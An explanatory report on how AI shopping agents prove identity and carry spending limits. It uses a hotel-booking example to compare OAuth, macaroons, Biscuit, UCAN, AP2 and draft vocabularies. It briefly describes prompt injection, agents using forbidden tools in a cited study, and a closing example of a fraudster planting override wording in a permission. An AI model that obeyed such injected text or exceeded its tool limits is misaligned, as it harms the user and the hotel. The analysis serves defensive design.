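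It may soon be easier to register an agent with one network if it is already registered with another. In September, Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International agreed to work on common requirements for certifying agents, according to Biometric Update's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*. They want to link every agent to a validated operator, cardholder or organisation. Each network would still run its own checks and make its own decisions.

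### Identifiers for single agents

With a provider-level signature, the hotel can't tell one customer's agent from another's. Suppose one of the provider's agents keeps reserving rooms and cancelling them an hour later. The hotel can either block the provider, which also shuts out the traveller, or put up with the cancellations.

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose identifiers for single instances of AI systems, such as one chat session with a model. They compare these to aircraft identifiers, which pick out one Boeing 747 and also lead to information about others of the same type. Someone about to deal with an AI system could use its identifier to look up its safety certifications, for example. After an incident, an investigator could use it to find out whom to question, or whom to ask to shut the system down. Chan and colleagues think the case for identifiers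 is strongest where AI systems can have large effects, such as when they make payments or contact people.

Web Bot Auth could carry such an identifier, because it lets an agent add lines to a request and include them in its signature. The provider might label the traveller's agent "instance 4071". The hotel could then block the agent that keeps cancelling and still serve the traveller's. It could also tell that a request to change a booking came from the agent that made the booking. If the traveller disputed the charge, the provider could look up who was using instance 4071 that night.

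The label is only as reliable as the provider that assigns it. A careless provider might give two agents the same number, and a dishonest one might issue a new number whenever a hotel blocks the old one. The label also can't distinguish between copies that share an agent's keys, unless the provider runs every copy on its own servers and gives each copy its own number.

A permanent label would also let hotels compare records and work out where the traveller had been looking for rooms, even if none of them knew her name. Meunier and Major advise against long-lived, globally unique key identifiers for this kind of reason. The provider could instead use a different label at each hotel, so that a hotel can recognise her agent when it returns but can't match it with the agent that visited a competitor. But a hotel that has blocked a troublesome agent would then have no shared label it could use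 to warn the others.

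## Signed permissions that state their own limits

A signed booking request can give the hotel the provider's name, but it doesn't include the traveller's $600 ceiling. The hotel could learn the ceiling from a server it trusts or from a document it can check itself. OAuth, the web's usual standard for granting access, relies on a trusted server.

### Scopes and tokens in OAuth

Suppose the traveller has an account with a hotel chain and uses OAuth to let her agent book through it. As in the photo-printing example, she logs in with the chain and approves a list of what the agent may do, and the agent's software receives an access token.

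The items on the list, called scopes, are short strings such as "profile" or "bookings.create". *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), an extension of the standard, leaves each service to define what its scopes mean. One chain's "bookings.create" might cover any room at any price, while another's might cover only refundable rooms. A fixed string is also a clumsy way to express a limit that each customer chooses. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension from 2023, lets software request structured permissions with fields such as an amount and a currency, but each service still defines its own fields.

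A token from the chain is therefore almost useless to an independent hotel. Even if the hotel can read the token and verify the chain's signature, it learns only what the agent may do at the chain.

### Recording who acts for whom

An agent that uses several services may need a different token for each. With token exchange, software sends one of its existing tokens to an authorisation server and asks for a new one that another service will accept. The new token can have a narrower scope.

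Jones and colleagues distinguish two results. If the software sends only a token that represents the traveller, the new token lets it impersonate her, and the receiving service can't tell the two apart. If the software also sends a token that represents the agent, the server can issue one that names both, which Jones and colleagues call delegation. Decoded, such a token might look like this:

```
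{
  "iss": "https://login.provider.example",  # server that issued it
  "aud": "https://hotel.example",           # where it is valid
  "sub": "traveller-83",                    # on whose behalf
  "act": { "sub": "booking-agent-4071" },   # who is acting
  "scope": "bookings.create",
  "exp": 1799985600                         # when it expires
}
```

If the hotel trusts login.provider.example and the signature is valid, it can conclude that this server accepted booking-agent-4071 as acting for traveller-83. The token doesn't show that the traveller approved this booking, or any price, because the server wrote it and she signed nothing. Before issuing a token, the server can check a related field, "may_act", which identifies a party allowed to become the actor but doesn't limit what that party may spend.

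The standard doesn't specify how the hotel comes to trust the server. It also treats each exchange as a one-time event, so the new token may keep working after the traveller cancels the original.

### A permission that the traveller signs

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose adding a statement signed by the user. The traveller first logs in to an OpenID provider, a service that lets people sign in to many websites with one account. She registers her agent there, or the agent's vendor does it in the background. She then signs a delegation token specifying what the agent may do.

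The agent carries three tokens. The user ID token, which an OpenID provider already signs when somebody logs in, contains information about the traveller. The agent ID token identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and known limitations. The delegation token refers to both of these, for example by including their hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the originals. It also contains the limits and either an expiry time or an address where services can check whether she has withdrawn the permission.

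The hotel verifies the traveller's signature on the delegation token and checks that the hashes match the two ID tokens. It asks the OpenID provider whether those tokens are valid, then compares the $540 price with the $600 limit. If a fraudster attached the traveller's delegation token to a different agent, that agent's ID token wouldn't match the hash.

This gives the hotel much better evidence than token exchange, because the person who set the limit has signed it. But the hotel still has to trust the OpenID provider, and the traveller needs software that keeps a signing key for her. The user ID token may also contain more information about her than the hotel needs. South and colleagues suggest verifiable credentials, a W3C standard for signed statements, as an alternative that lets an agent reveal only selected facts. They add that OpenID has better-tested support for renewing and withdrawing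 tokens.

Someone also has to turn the traveller's wishes into limits that software can enforce. In South and colleagues' example, a user lets an agent read and write to the "projectAlpha" directories but not to folders with financial records. A language model turns this into a formal rule, which the user reviews and corrects. South and colleagues prefer rules about resources, such as files and tools, to rules about tasks, because conventional software can reliably enforce limits on resources. The traveller's ban on disclosing passport data suits this approach because she can withhold the file from the agent. "Book one suitable room" is harder to turn into a list of resources. South and colleagues do not test how accurately models translate such instructions, and leave that to future work.

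### Capabilities and the confused deputy

In computer security, a capability is a digital token that identifies one resource and gives whoever holds the token permission to use it. A cloakroom ticket works the same way. It identifies one coat, and the attendant returns that coat to whoever hands over the ticket, without asking for a name.

Capabilities address the confused deputy problem described earlier, in which Alice got Bob's service to overwrite his billing log. Bucci and colleagues blame the separation between naming a resource and having permission to use it, which let Alice name the log and have the service overwrite it with its own permission.

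The hotel's booking software could make the same mistake. It has permission to cancel any booking, so if an agent asks it to cancel booking 5521, it might do so even though 5521 belongs to another guest. With capabilities, the hotel would give the traveller's agent a token for booking 5520 when it confirms her room. Anyone cancelling a booking would have to present the token for that booking.

A capability that covers many resources can bring the problem back. If one token lets an agent cancel any of a company's fifty bookings, each request has to name the booking separately. Bucci and colleagues propose that the holder make a narrower token for the one booking and send that instead. Capabilities don't prevent prompt injection. A hostile web page could still cause the traveller's agent to cancel her own room, though the agent couldn't cancel anyone else's.

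Bucci and colleagues judge online systems against seven features of sharing in everyday life, a list they credit to Marc Stiegler. For instance, people can share only part of a permission, combine permissions from different people, and share across organisations that don't trust each other. OAuth supports some of this, but usually someone has to ask a server for each new token. Macaroons let the holder of a token narrow it without asking anyone.

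### A macaroon worked by hand

Researchers at Google and their colleagues published the macaroon design in 2014. It uses HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short string. Anyone with the key can reproduce the string from the same message, but nobody can feasibly produce it without the key or work out the key from the string.

Suppose a payment service, wallet.example, pays hotels on the traveller's behalf. It has a secret key K and issues a macaroon for her account. Each condition someone later adds to the macaroon is called a caveat. The four-character results below are invented, and real ones are much longer.

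```
id   = "account 83: pay hotels"
sig0 = HMAC(K, id)                       = 9f2c
sig1 = HMAC(sig0, "max $600")            = 41ab
sig2 = HMAC(sig1, "only hotel.example")  = d07e
```

The wallet computes 9f2c and sends it to the traveller's phone along with the id. Her phone uses 9f2c as the key for the caveat "max $600", which produces 41ab. The phone gives the agent the id, the caveat and 41ab, but not 9f2c. The agent chooses a hotel and asks a helper to make the payment. The agent uses 41ab as the key for a second caveat, "only hotel.example", which produces d07e, and gives the helper the id, both caveats and d07e.

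When the wallet receives the helper's macaroon, it starts with K and recomputes all three strings. If the last one is d07e, nobody has altered the id or the caveats. The wallet then pays only if the price is at most $600 and the payment is going to hotel.example.

To remove "only hotel.example", the helper would have to present 41ab, which it never received and can't work out from d07e. To remove "max $600" and keep the other caveat, it would need HMAC(9f2c, "only hotel.example"), but 9f2c never left the traveller's phone. If the helper changes "$600" to "$900", the wallet's result will no longer match d07e. The helper can add "max $900" as a third caveat, but the $600 limit still applies because the wallet requires every caveat to hold.

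These limits apply only to the people and programs that receive the narrower macaroon. The agent still has 41ab, so it can pay other hotels. A thief who copies the helper's macaroon can use it within the same limits. The wallet has to reject any macaroon with a caveat it doesn't understand, because ignoring a condition has the same effect as deleting it.

The hotel doesn't have K, so it can't tell d07e from a made-up string. If the wallet gave K to the hotel, the hotel could check the macaroon, but it could also make a new one for the same account with no caveats. So the hotel has to ask the wallet to check the macaroon. That is easy for a payment, because the wallet takes part anyway. For other permissions, the hotel would have to find an issuer that it trusts and that is online to answer.

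Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, a system in which software matches an AI agent's permissions to the meaning of its task and puts them in a macaroon. The software might choose permissions that are too broad, but agents that later receive the macaroon can't broaden them further.

### Biscuit and UCAN

Biscuit, an open-source token format, replaces the shared secret with public-key signatures. The traveller's software writes a first block that contains her permission and a new public key, then signs it with her private key. It gives the agent this block and the private key that matches the new public key.

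To add a limit, the agent writes a second block with the limit and another new public key. It signs this block with the private key it received, then gives the helper both blocks and only the newest private key. The helper can't drop the second block, because using the first block alone would require the private key that the agent kept. A holder can seal the token so that nobody can add more blocks.

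The hotel needs only the traveller's public key to start checking. It uses that key to verify the first block, which contains the public key for verifying the second. The hotel can't forge a broader permission, because public keys can't create signatures.

UCAN (User-Controlled Authorization Network) uses a separate signed document for each handover. The traveller signs one that allows the agent, identified by its public key, to spend up to $600. The agent signs another that allows the helper, also identified by its public key, to spend up to $600 at hotel.example. The helper attaches both documents to the booking request and signs it with its own private key. The hotel verifies all three signatures, checks that each recipient signed the next step, and applies the limits from both documents.

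A thief who copies these documents can't use them without the helper's private key, which the helper never sends. With Biscuit, the newest private key normally travels with an unsealed token, so anyone who steals the token can use it. But UCAN also lets the hotel see the public key of everyone in the chain, which may let it recognise the same traveller or helper later.

Both designs let the hotel check a permission without contacting its issuer, but a valid chain can start from a key the hotel doesn't know. The hotel therefore needs a bank, wallet or other party it trusts to connect that key with someone who can pay.

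### A chain of three agents

Suppose the traveller gives the job to agent A, which plans trips. A asks agent B, from another company, to find a room, and B asks agent C to book it. Token exchange can record this history by nesting one actor inside another:

```
"act": { "sub": "agent-C",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-B",
    "act": { "sub": "agent-A" } } }
```

The outermost entry is the current actor, so the hotel is dealing with C. Under the standard by Jones and colleagues, the hotel may not use the earlier entries when it decides on access. It can read B's name, but refusing the request because of past trouble with B's company would violate the standard.

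The nested record may also be missing or incomplete. The draft standard *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the existing standard allows nesting but has no common rules for preserving or checking the chain over several exchanges. The hotel can therefore lack a reliable record of the path even when every exchange is valid.

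The traveller's limits can also be lost between systems. If B's server has no field for a price, A might exchange a token with a $600 limit for one whose only scope is "bookings.create". The hotel then receives no limit, even though nobody has signed a larger one. Developers sometimes have to build their own link between systems. South's example is tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to outside tools. As of October 2025, the protocol did not fully standardise how such a server should log in to the service behind it.

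Prasad and colleagues propose two ways to establish the chain. In a "declared" chain, the hotel relies on the authorisation server's account of who took part. In a "verified" chain, each agent also signs its own step, and each new record includes a hash of the earlier ones. The hotel may see the whole chain, selected agents or only the current one. Showing fewer agents protects the companies' business relationships, but a hotel can refuse requests that came through B only if it can see B.

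Even a verified chain can leave out an agent. If C has a fourth agent choose the room and then sends the request as its own, only C signs. The proposal also doesn't cover whether the contents of a request are safe. C could sign a booking for the wrong dates, and the signature would still be valid.

If C books the wrong dates, Bucci and colleagues propose that each party blame whoever it delegated to. The traveller would complain to A's company, which would turn to B's company, which would turn to C's. None of them needs to know everyone else in the chain. But agents can't be responsible parties, so this works only if a person or company takes responsibility for each agent and keeps records. If B's company has closed, A's company can show what it asked B to do but may not be able to prove what B told C.

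The Agent Credential Attestation Protocol, an individual proposal to the IETF (2026), would put a hash of the human's original instruction in every credential. Each credential would also have to grant narrower permissions than its parent and expire no later. If the traveller kept her instruction, she could prove afterwards that it was the one that started the chain. The hotel couldn't read the instruction from the hash, and the hash wouldn't show whether B had passed the instruction on correctly.

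Engineers haven't agreed on a format. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes its own signed record of each handover. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent who acts for whom across different kinds of token. None of these formats would by itself stop A from giving two helpers $600 each. Preventing that requires a shared count of what the helpers have spent.

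### Booking the room with AP2

The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, applies signed permissions to purchases. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, treats the agent as a potential attacker, so conventional software has to perform every check, and the screen where the user approves a purchase can't rely on a language model.

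AP2's signed permissions are called mandates. An open mandate sets conditions for a purchase that the agent hasn't chosen yet, and a closed mandate authorises one specific purchase. A checkout mandate covers what the agent buys, and a payment mandate covers how it pays. If the traveller is present when the agent finds a room, she can approve the closed mandates herself. If she is asleep, the agent has to use open mandates that she approved earlier.

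Before she goes to bed, the agent drafts two open mandates. The checkout mandate lists two hotels and the rooms she would accept. A simplified payment mandate might look like this:

```
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.amount_range",
      "currency": "USD", "max": 60000 },      # $600 in cents
    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": [ "Hotel A", "Hotel B" ] },
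    { "type": "payment.reference",
      "conditional_transaction_id": "A4wG..." }  # checkout mandate
  ],
  "cnf": "the agent's public key",
  "exp": 1799985600                           # when it expires
}
```

She reads the conditions on the trusted screen and approves them, for example with her fingerprint. The software behind the screen signs both mandates. Because the mandates include the agent's public key, a thief who copies them can't use them without the agent's private key.

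At three in the morning, the agent finds a $540 room at Hotel A. The hotel sends it a signed offer with the room, price and terms. The agent puts a hash of this offer in two closed mandates and signs them with its own key. It sends the payment mandates to the traveller's credential provider, such as her digital wallet, which checks them and returns a payment token. The agent then sends the token and the checkout mandates to the hotel.

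| Who checks | What they check |
|---|---|
| Credential provider and, where involved, the card network | The amount, payee and other payment conditions match the traveller's open payment mandate |
| Hotel | The offer is the one it signed, and the hotel and room match her open checkout mandate |
| Hotel's payment processor | The payment token is valid for this purchase |

The hotel never needs to see the $600 ceiling, and the traveller doesn't want it to know that she would have paid another $60. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines conditions for merchants and items but not for prices. The *Payment Mandate* contains the amount range, which the credential provider checks. If the agent tries to book a $900 room, the provider should refuse to issue a payment token.

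But the amount range applies to the payment, not the total price of the room. If Hotel A asks for a $100 deposit on a $900 room, the deposit passes the $600 check, and the hotel has no price limit to compare with the total. The traveller could then book a room that costs more than she allowed, even though every check succeeded. A separate condition on the total price would fix this, and AP2 lets people define new conditions if they specify how to evaluate them.

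AP2's documentation is also inconsistent about how to write the maximum amount. It defines the amount in cents, and its sample mandate has 20000 for $200, but another example for the same field has 100.50, which isn't a whole number of cents. A program that read a limit of 60000 as dollars would let the agent spend $60,000 instead of $600.

Some of the traveller's other limits don't fit the conditions AP2 defines. An item has to match an identifier on her list, which works for a particular pair of shoes but less well for "a quiet room near the station". No condition covers her ban on disclosing passport data. AP2's current scope also excludes delegation from one shopping agent to another, so the protocol doesn't define how A would pass a narrower mandate to B.

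AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* says that if a request is too vague, the hotel can return an error that brings the traveller back to approve the final booking. This protects her, but it may delay the booking for hours if she is asleep.

An agent can find out in advance whether a hotel accepts mandates if the hotel lists its support for them in a public file on its website. *AP2 Mandates* describes how businesses can do this under the Universal Commerce Protocol, a related shopping standard.

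### The evidence that remains

After the purchase, the hotel signs a checkout receipt and its payment processor signs a payment receipt. If the traveller claims a week later that she never agreed to stay at Hotel A, the hotel can produce the checkout mandates, its signed offer for $540 and the checkout receipt. The credential provider can produce the payment receipt and the payment mandates with the $600 ceiling. The hashes show that all these documents concern the same purchase.

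The hotel would have much less evidence if the agent had used a borrowed login. However, AP2 leaves it to card networks, contracts and courts to determine how long companies must keep the documents, how to retrieve them and who wins the dispute.

The value of the evidence also depends on who signed the open mandates. The traveller can sign them herself, but AP2 also allows a trusted provider to sign for her. The sample open mandates use a key labelled "agent-provider-key-1". When a provider signs, the signature proves only that the provider said she had approved the conditions, so it is weaker evidence if she claims that the provider never showed them to her.

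In Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google and has contributed to the FIDO Alliance, the chain starts with a financial institution. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says AP2 is for expressing and communicating permissions, while Verifiable Intent is for proving them.

In the hotel example, an issuer such as the traveller's bank signs the first layer, which links her identity to her card. This layer lasts about a year, according to a summary by the Legal Context Protocol. The traveller signs the second layer, which contains the conditions for the purchase. If she confirms the final booking herself, these two layers are enough, and the agent only forwards them. According to the project's own description, *Verifiable Intent*, an agent that acts alone adds a third layer for the room it has chosen.

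The hotel can rely on the card system to vouch for the traveller, which addresses the problem of the unknown first key in Biscuit and UCAN. It also makes the scheme most useful to people whose bank is willing to issue the first layer. The hotel and the bank can see different parts of the record, so the traveller doesn't have to show the hotel all her payment details or the bank everything she bought.

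Mastercard has published the specification as open source and says it is designed to work with other payment networks. The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent, co-developed with Google* reports that the specification gives merchants enough information to judge whether to ask for further confirmation. That would help a hotel that is cautious about an unusual booking, but Verifiable Intent, like AP2, leaves others to resolve disputes.

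### What a valid permission can't prove

Suppose the traveller tells her agent to find a hotel near her conference. The agent gets the location wrong and drafts a mandate that lists two hotels near the airport. She recognises the hotel brands, doesn't notice the addresses and approves the mandate with her fingerprint. The agent then books an airport hotel for $540. Every signature is valid, and the booking is within the mandate's limits.

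AP2's documentation presents mandates as proof of the user's intent and as an answer to misinterpretation by agents. They protect well against an agent that departs from the conditions after the traveller signs, but much less well against an error the agent put in the conditions beforehand, because the agent drafts the mandate. AP2 requires the agent to repeat back what it thinks she wants, which gives her a chance to notice such an error, but her signature doesn't prove that she caught it.

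She could reduce the risk by approving an exact room, but then she would have to be awake when the agent finds it. Letting the agent choose from twenty hotels is less work for her, but makes it more likely that she'll dislike the room. The agent might choose one with building work outside the window because it costs $15 less. Her permission would still cover the booking, and the hotel would have no reason to refuse it.

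## Giving permissions a meaning that every system shares

Suppose the traveller signs a permission that reads "may book travel", and her agent presents it to an airline, a hotel and a bank. All three can confirm that she signed those words and that nobody has changed them, but each can reasonably interpret them differently. The airline may think they cover a non-refundable ticket and the fee for changing it later. The hotel may think they cover a room she pays for on arrival, but not a prepaid one. The bank may decide that permission to book doesn't include permission to pay and refuse the charge, or it may approve any payment to a business that counts as travel, including a cruise line.

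A signature protects a permission's text from being changed, but it doesn't ensure that every system interprets the text the same way, and engineers haven't agreed on definitions. According to a TinyFish newsletter, a survey presented to IETF participants in May 2026 counted 32 proposals on agent authorisation, including three with the same acronym, chosen independently.

### The hotel permission written four ways

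The simplest form of permission is an OAuth scope, such as "book-room-max-600". A person can guess what this means, but software can only compare it with a list of known strings. If the string isn't on a hotel's list, the hotel's software can't evaluate any part of it, including the limit of 600.

The structured permissions mentioned earlier come from *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023), a proposed IETF standard. Each has a "type" that determines what it is about, so the traveller's might look like this:

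```
"authorization_details": [ {
  "type": "https://chain.example/room-booking",
  "rooms": 1,
  "max_total": 600,
  "currency": "USD",
  "check_out_before": "2027-03-01"
} ]
```

An independent hotel can read that "max_total" is 600 but can't be sure whether that includes tax, because the chain decides what the fields of its own type mean. The standard gives services no common way to describe their types, so developers have to rely on separate arrangements with each service. A draft IETF extension would let software look up the descriptions.

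Policy languages express the conditions as a small program. In Cedar, the permission might be:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"booking-agent-4071",
  action == Action::"bookRoom",
  resource
) when {
  context.totalCents <= 60000 &&
  context.currency == "USD" &&
  context.checkOut < datetime("2027-03-01")
};
```

A hotel with Cedar software can evaluate the rule's logic exactly. But the traveller chose the names "bookRoom" and "totalCents", and the check fails if the hotel's system calls the price "rate". Madhira (2026), in *Digital Identity for Agentic Systems*, points out that Cedar and a similar language, Rego, mainly serve organisations that write rules for their own systems. Here the traveller writes the rule and the hotel has to apply it.

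ODRL (Open Digital Rights Language), a web standard for stating what people may do with data and other content, has more shared vocabulary. Its term "dateTime" means the time when someone uses a permission, so a limit of 1 March would clearly apply to the date of the booking, not the dates of the stay. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) notes that ODRL already accepts agents as parties to a policy. But Lee and Lee found nothing in it that restricts how an agent delegates work to other agents, so the traveller's ban on sub-agents would need an extension to ODRL.

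Finally, the traveller could write: "One room, up to $600 including tax, checking out before 1 March 2027. Don't give anyone my passport number." A language model at the hotel can interpret this without any prior arrangement, which is a great advantage over the other three forms. But another model, or the same model on another day, may interpret it differently.

### A shared core of terms

Madhira wants independent systems to reach the same decision about the same signed permission. The proposal standardises the permission itself but lets companies choose the signed document that contains it and the software that enforces it. Each limit belongs to one of four types: a number, a time window, a list of allowed or forbidden values, or a text pattern. The software refuses a request if it breaks any limit, if it lacks a field that a limit mentions, or if the software doesn't recognise a limit's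 type. The receiver's own rules can narrow the permission but not widen it.

In Madhira's worked example, an insurer allows its agent to settle certain car-damage claims for $500 to $5,000 on one day in April. The agent asks a body shop's system to accept $3,200 for a collision. The system verifies the insurer's signature, confirms that the permission names the body shop as its audience, and makes the agent prove that it holds the right key. It then checks the date, amount and type of claim, and accepts. It would refuse a $7,500 settlement and keep a signed record of which limit the request had exceeded.

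To make the field names match, Madhira lists 27 core terms, such as "core.amount" and "core.currency_code", which industries can extend with their own vocabularies. A hotel can keep its existing field names if it has a table that links them to the shared terms. If 1,000 providers and 10,000 hotels all used their own terms, engineers might have to reconcile 10 million pairs of vocabularies. With a shared core, each company would need only one table, or 11,000 in all.

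A mistake in such a table could change the meaning of every permission the hotel reads. Madhira considers an attacker who links a signed term to the wrong local field, and requires software to reject links between different types of data. But suppose the hotel links "core.amount" to its nightly rate. Both are amounts of money, so the link passes the type check, and a three-night stay at $540 a night appears to fit within a $600 limit. Madhira defines the term as the value "for the current action", which could mean one night or the whole stay. A travel vocabulary would have to specify which, and the hotel and the traveller's software would have to use the same version of it.

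The proposal comes from a single-author research paper and is not under consideration by a standards body. Its main scenarios, in insurance and aerospace, are analytical examples of how the method should work and don't measure how often it does.

### The Agent Authorization Envelope

A more detailed specification comes from Kroehl (2026), in *Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)*. An envelope is a signed document with three blocks, which state what the agent may do, within what limits, and when. The traveller's might contain:

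```
"mandate":     { "actions": ["book", "pay"],
                 "purpose": "One hotel room" },
"constraints": { "max_transaction_value":
                   { "value": 600, "currency": "USD" } },
"validity":    { "not_before": "2027-01-15T00:00:00Z",
                 "not_after":  "2027-02-28T23:59:59Z",
                 "single_use": true }
```

The hotel verifies the signature, makes the agent prove that it controls the identity named in the envelope, and checks the action, price and time, all without asking the issuer whether to accept the booking. But Kroehl warns that calling this "offline" without qualification would be inaccurate, because the hotel may have to retrieve the issuer's public key or check whether someone has withdrawn the envelope. The current version postpones some of these lookups until there is a safe way to make them. Until then, a hotel that can't check for withdrawals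 has to refuse any envelope that requires this check, including Kroehl's own sample.

The shared vocabulary has only six actions: read, write, delete, pay, invoke and delegate. Kroehl's travel example uses "book", which isn't one of them. Industries are meant to publish their own extensions, and the draft doesn't set up a central registry for them. If the traveller's software used only the six shared actions, it would have to translate "book" as "write", which covers creating or changing anything. Her agent could then also change reservations she had already made.

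A hotel that doesn't understand a limit must refuse the envelope, unless the issuer has marked that limit as optional, in which case the hotel may ignore the limit. This rule makes sense for a spending ceiling. But if the traveller adds her own condition, such as "no building work nearby", hotels that don't know the term will either turn her agent away or ignore the condition.

For closer control, an envelope can include rules that use only three kinds of test: an exact match, a list of allowed values, and a range of whole numbers. An issuer can also mark a rule "hold" instead of "allow". The traveller could allow prices up to $600 and hold those from $601 to $700. The hotel's software would then report a $640 booking as pending, and she could sign an approval for that booking alone.

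Kroehl requires any two programs that evaluate the same rules and the same request to produce byte-for-byte identical results. A separately written second implementation reproduced all 26 published test cases. This is good evidence that the logic is unambiguous, but it doesn't establish what the words mean. The range test has no field for a unit, so both programs could accept 60000 as within a range whether it means dollars or cents.

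Kroehl also had to exclude clocks and counters from these tests to get identical results. A rule that allows a $600 payment will therefore allow it again a minute later, because the limit applies to each payment, not the total. The hotel needs some other way to stop repeat payments, such as the "single_use" setting. Each result also lists the values and limits that the software tested, so anyone who receives the record learns the traveller's limit.

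The third version, from September, expires on 10 March 2027. Kroehl submitted the draft in May to the editor who handles documents from outside the IETF's working groups, but the editor removed it from that process in July. The draft therefore has no official backing, although Kroehl says it is based on a system in use since March 2026.

### From a spoken request to a signed rule

Engineers at Alibaba have concentrated on the step before this, turning a person's words into a rule. *Agent Operation Authorization* (Liu and Zhu, 2025) gives the example of a user who says "Buy something cheap on Nov 11 night". The agent interprets this and proposes a rule to an authorisation server, which shows the proposal to the user. Once the user approves it, the server issues a signed token that the agent can present to the shop. The token records how the request changed, for instance that "cheap" became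 $50 and "night" became midnight to 6 a.m.

The draft's own sample shows how easily this can go wrong. The user's "Nov 11" becomes "Dec 11" in the text describing the approved purchase, and the rule the shop enforces contains neither date. The rule only requires an amount of at most 50.0 and an hour before six, with no currency or time zone. The token becomes valid at 10:10 on 11 November and expires on the 16th. If the rule uses the same time zone as those times, it allows a purchase on any of the next five mornings, but not on 11 November. This is only a sample in a first draft, but every signature on such a token would be valid despite these problems.

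*Agent Operation Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and Krishnan, 2026) revised the design in March. The agent no longer has to send the user's original words, and it writes its proposal in Rego. The server shows the resulting operation on its own screen and signs a record of what it showed and what the user clicked. This protects against a model that misinterprets the request, as long as the user notices the mistake. The design treats the language model as untrusted but relies on the rest of the agent's software.

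The sample token in the March version contains only a label for the rule, "opa-policy-789", and the server keeps the rule. The shop has an arrangement with that server, so it can look up the rule. A hotel without such an arrangement could verify the signature but couldn't read the limit. It might have to rely on the description in the signed record, which was meant for the user, not for booking software.

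The March version expired on 17 September. The same engineers, with co-authors from Cisco and Okta, have since moved the idea into Rich Authorization Requests. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample token that gives a web address for the rule, and it allows a service that refuses a request to specify what permission the agent needs. The address makes the rule easier to find, but the service still has to trust the server that signed the token. The design also adds a new risk, because a rule in Rego is a program, and a malicious agent could submit one that overloads the server or sends data elsewhere. The server should therefore restrict what such programs can do.

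A companion draft, *Rego Policy Language for OAuth 2.0 Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), defines the format for these rules. It expires on 11 December, and the framework on 7 January 2027. Both are individual proposals that no IETF working group has adopted.

### How a limit changes on the way

Neither version of Alibaba's original draft reports how often a model writes the wrong rule, and South and colleagues left that test to future work. Zhou and Zhang describe several systems that extract rules from policy documents or task descriptions. They note that a rule extracted this way is correct only if the translation preserves the intended restriction, and that the system can enforce only conditions it can observe. For example, "a quiet room" may become "not facing the street" because the hotel's database has no other related field.

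Lee and Lee measured a related problem in systems that companies use to share data under agreed policies. They made 90 separate edits to a sample agreement and tested each on 344,512 requests. Six of the edits changed only how the system classified a data field, for example as sensitive or not, and left the policy's text alone. All six changed what the policy allowed, but a program that looked for risky changes in the policy missed them all. In the same way, the traveller might forbid her agent to disclose "identity documents", and the hotel might later reclassify passport numbers as "registration data". Her signature would still be valid, but the ban would no longer cover her passport number.

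They also compared two ways of enforcing a duty to protect certain fields. When they stated the duty in the model's instructions, the protected data reached the model in all 105 cases, because an instruction doesn't remove anything from the data. When they turned the duty into a filter in ordinary software, the protected fields reached the model in none of 105 cases. But the filter checked only named fields, so protected information got through in all seven tests where it appeared elsewhere. A filter on the "passport number" field would likewise miss a number the traveller typed into a comments box.

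Another study, which Lee and Lee cite, tested whether agents follow restrictions on the tools they may use. When the restrictions were only in the prompt, rates of unauthorised use ranged from 48.5% to 68.5%. A list of permitted tools in the prompt reduced the rates to between 4% and 37%, and software that hid the forbidden tools reduced them to zero. The study didn't test translation, so it doesn't show how often a model would misread the traveller's $600, but it does add to the case for enforcing her limits in ordinary software.

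### A short menu or free composition

The main argument for a short menu of standard permissions, as for property law's closed list of rights, is that permissions would take less work to read. Courts would also have to interpret each entry only once.

A short menu can also lead people to grant too much. Suppose the traveller would pay $600 for a room, or $650 if it includes breakfast. If the menu allows only one price limit, she must either set it at $600 and miss rooms with breakfast that cost more, or set it at $650 and let her agent spend that much on a room without breakfast. Many people would choose the higher limit to avoid failed bookings, so a permission that is easy to read may be broader than the person wanted.

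Free composition lets her write exactly what she means, but every hotel then has to interpret it. If systems refuse whatever they don't understand, as Madhira and Kroehl both recommend, unusual terms also reduce the number of hotels that will accept her agent. Suppose that 80% of hotels understand each special term, and that understanding one term doesn't make a hotel more or less likely to understand another. Only 0.8³, or about 51%, would understand a permission with three special terms.

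People can avoid some of this by combining standard parts. The breakfast example needs only two rules: up to $600 for any room, and up to $650 if breakfast is included. A hotel that knows the terms for price and breakfast can evaluate both rules, even if it has never seen the terms combined. This doesn't help with wishes that have no defined term, but it handles many more cases than a fixed menu.

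### Whether language models change the balance

Language models weaken the argument for standard terms, because reading an unfamiliar permission no longer takes a person's time. A model can also flag an ambiguous phrase such as "before 1 March" for clarification. Businesses already accept plain-language emails from strangers, even though employees sometimes misread them.

But misreadings also cost money. If reading a permission with a model costs *r*, the model misreads a fraction *e* of them, and each misreading costs *L*, the average cost per booking is *r* + *eL*. Suppose reading costs one cent, the model misreads one permission in 200, and each misreading costs $300. The average is then $1.51, nearly all of it from errors. That is cheaper than paying a receptionist $5 to make a phone call, but much more expensive than checking a standard field. For the average to fall to ten cents, the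 model could misread only about one permission in 3,300.

This calculation treats errors as accidents, but a fraudster can look for wording that a model misreads. He could add a sentence to a permission telling the hotel's model that the ceiling no longer applies. Repeated attempts helped attackers in the July benchmarks described earlier. A fraudster can make many attempts through his own account with the same model, then use the successful wording at every hotel that relies on it. Hotels would have to replace the model or add other checks, whereas a programmer can usually find and fix an error in a standard rule.

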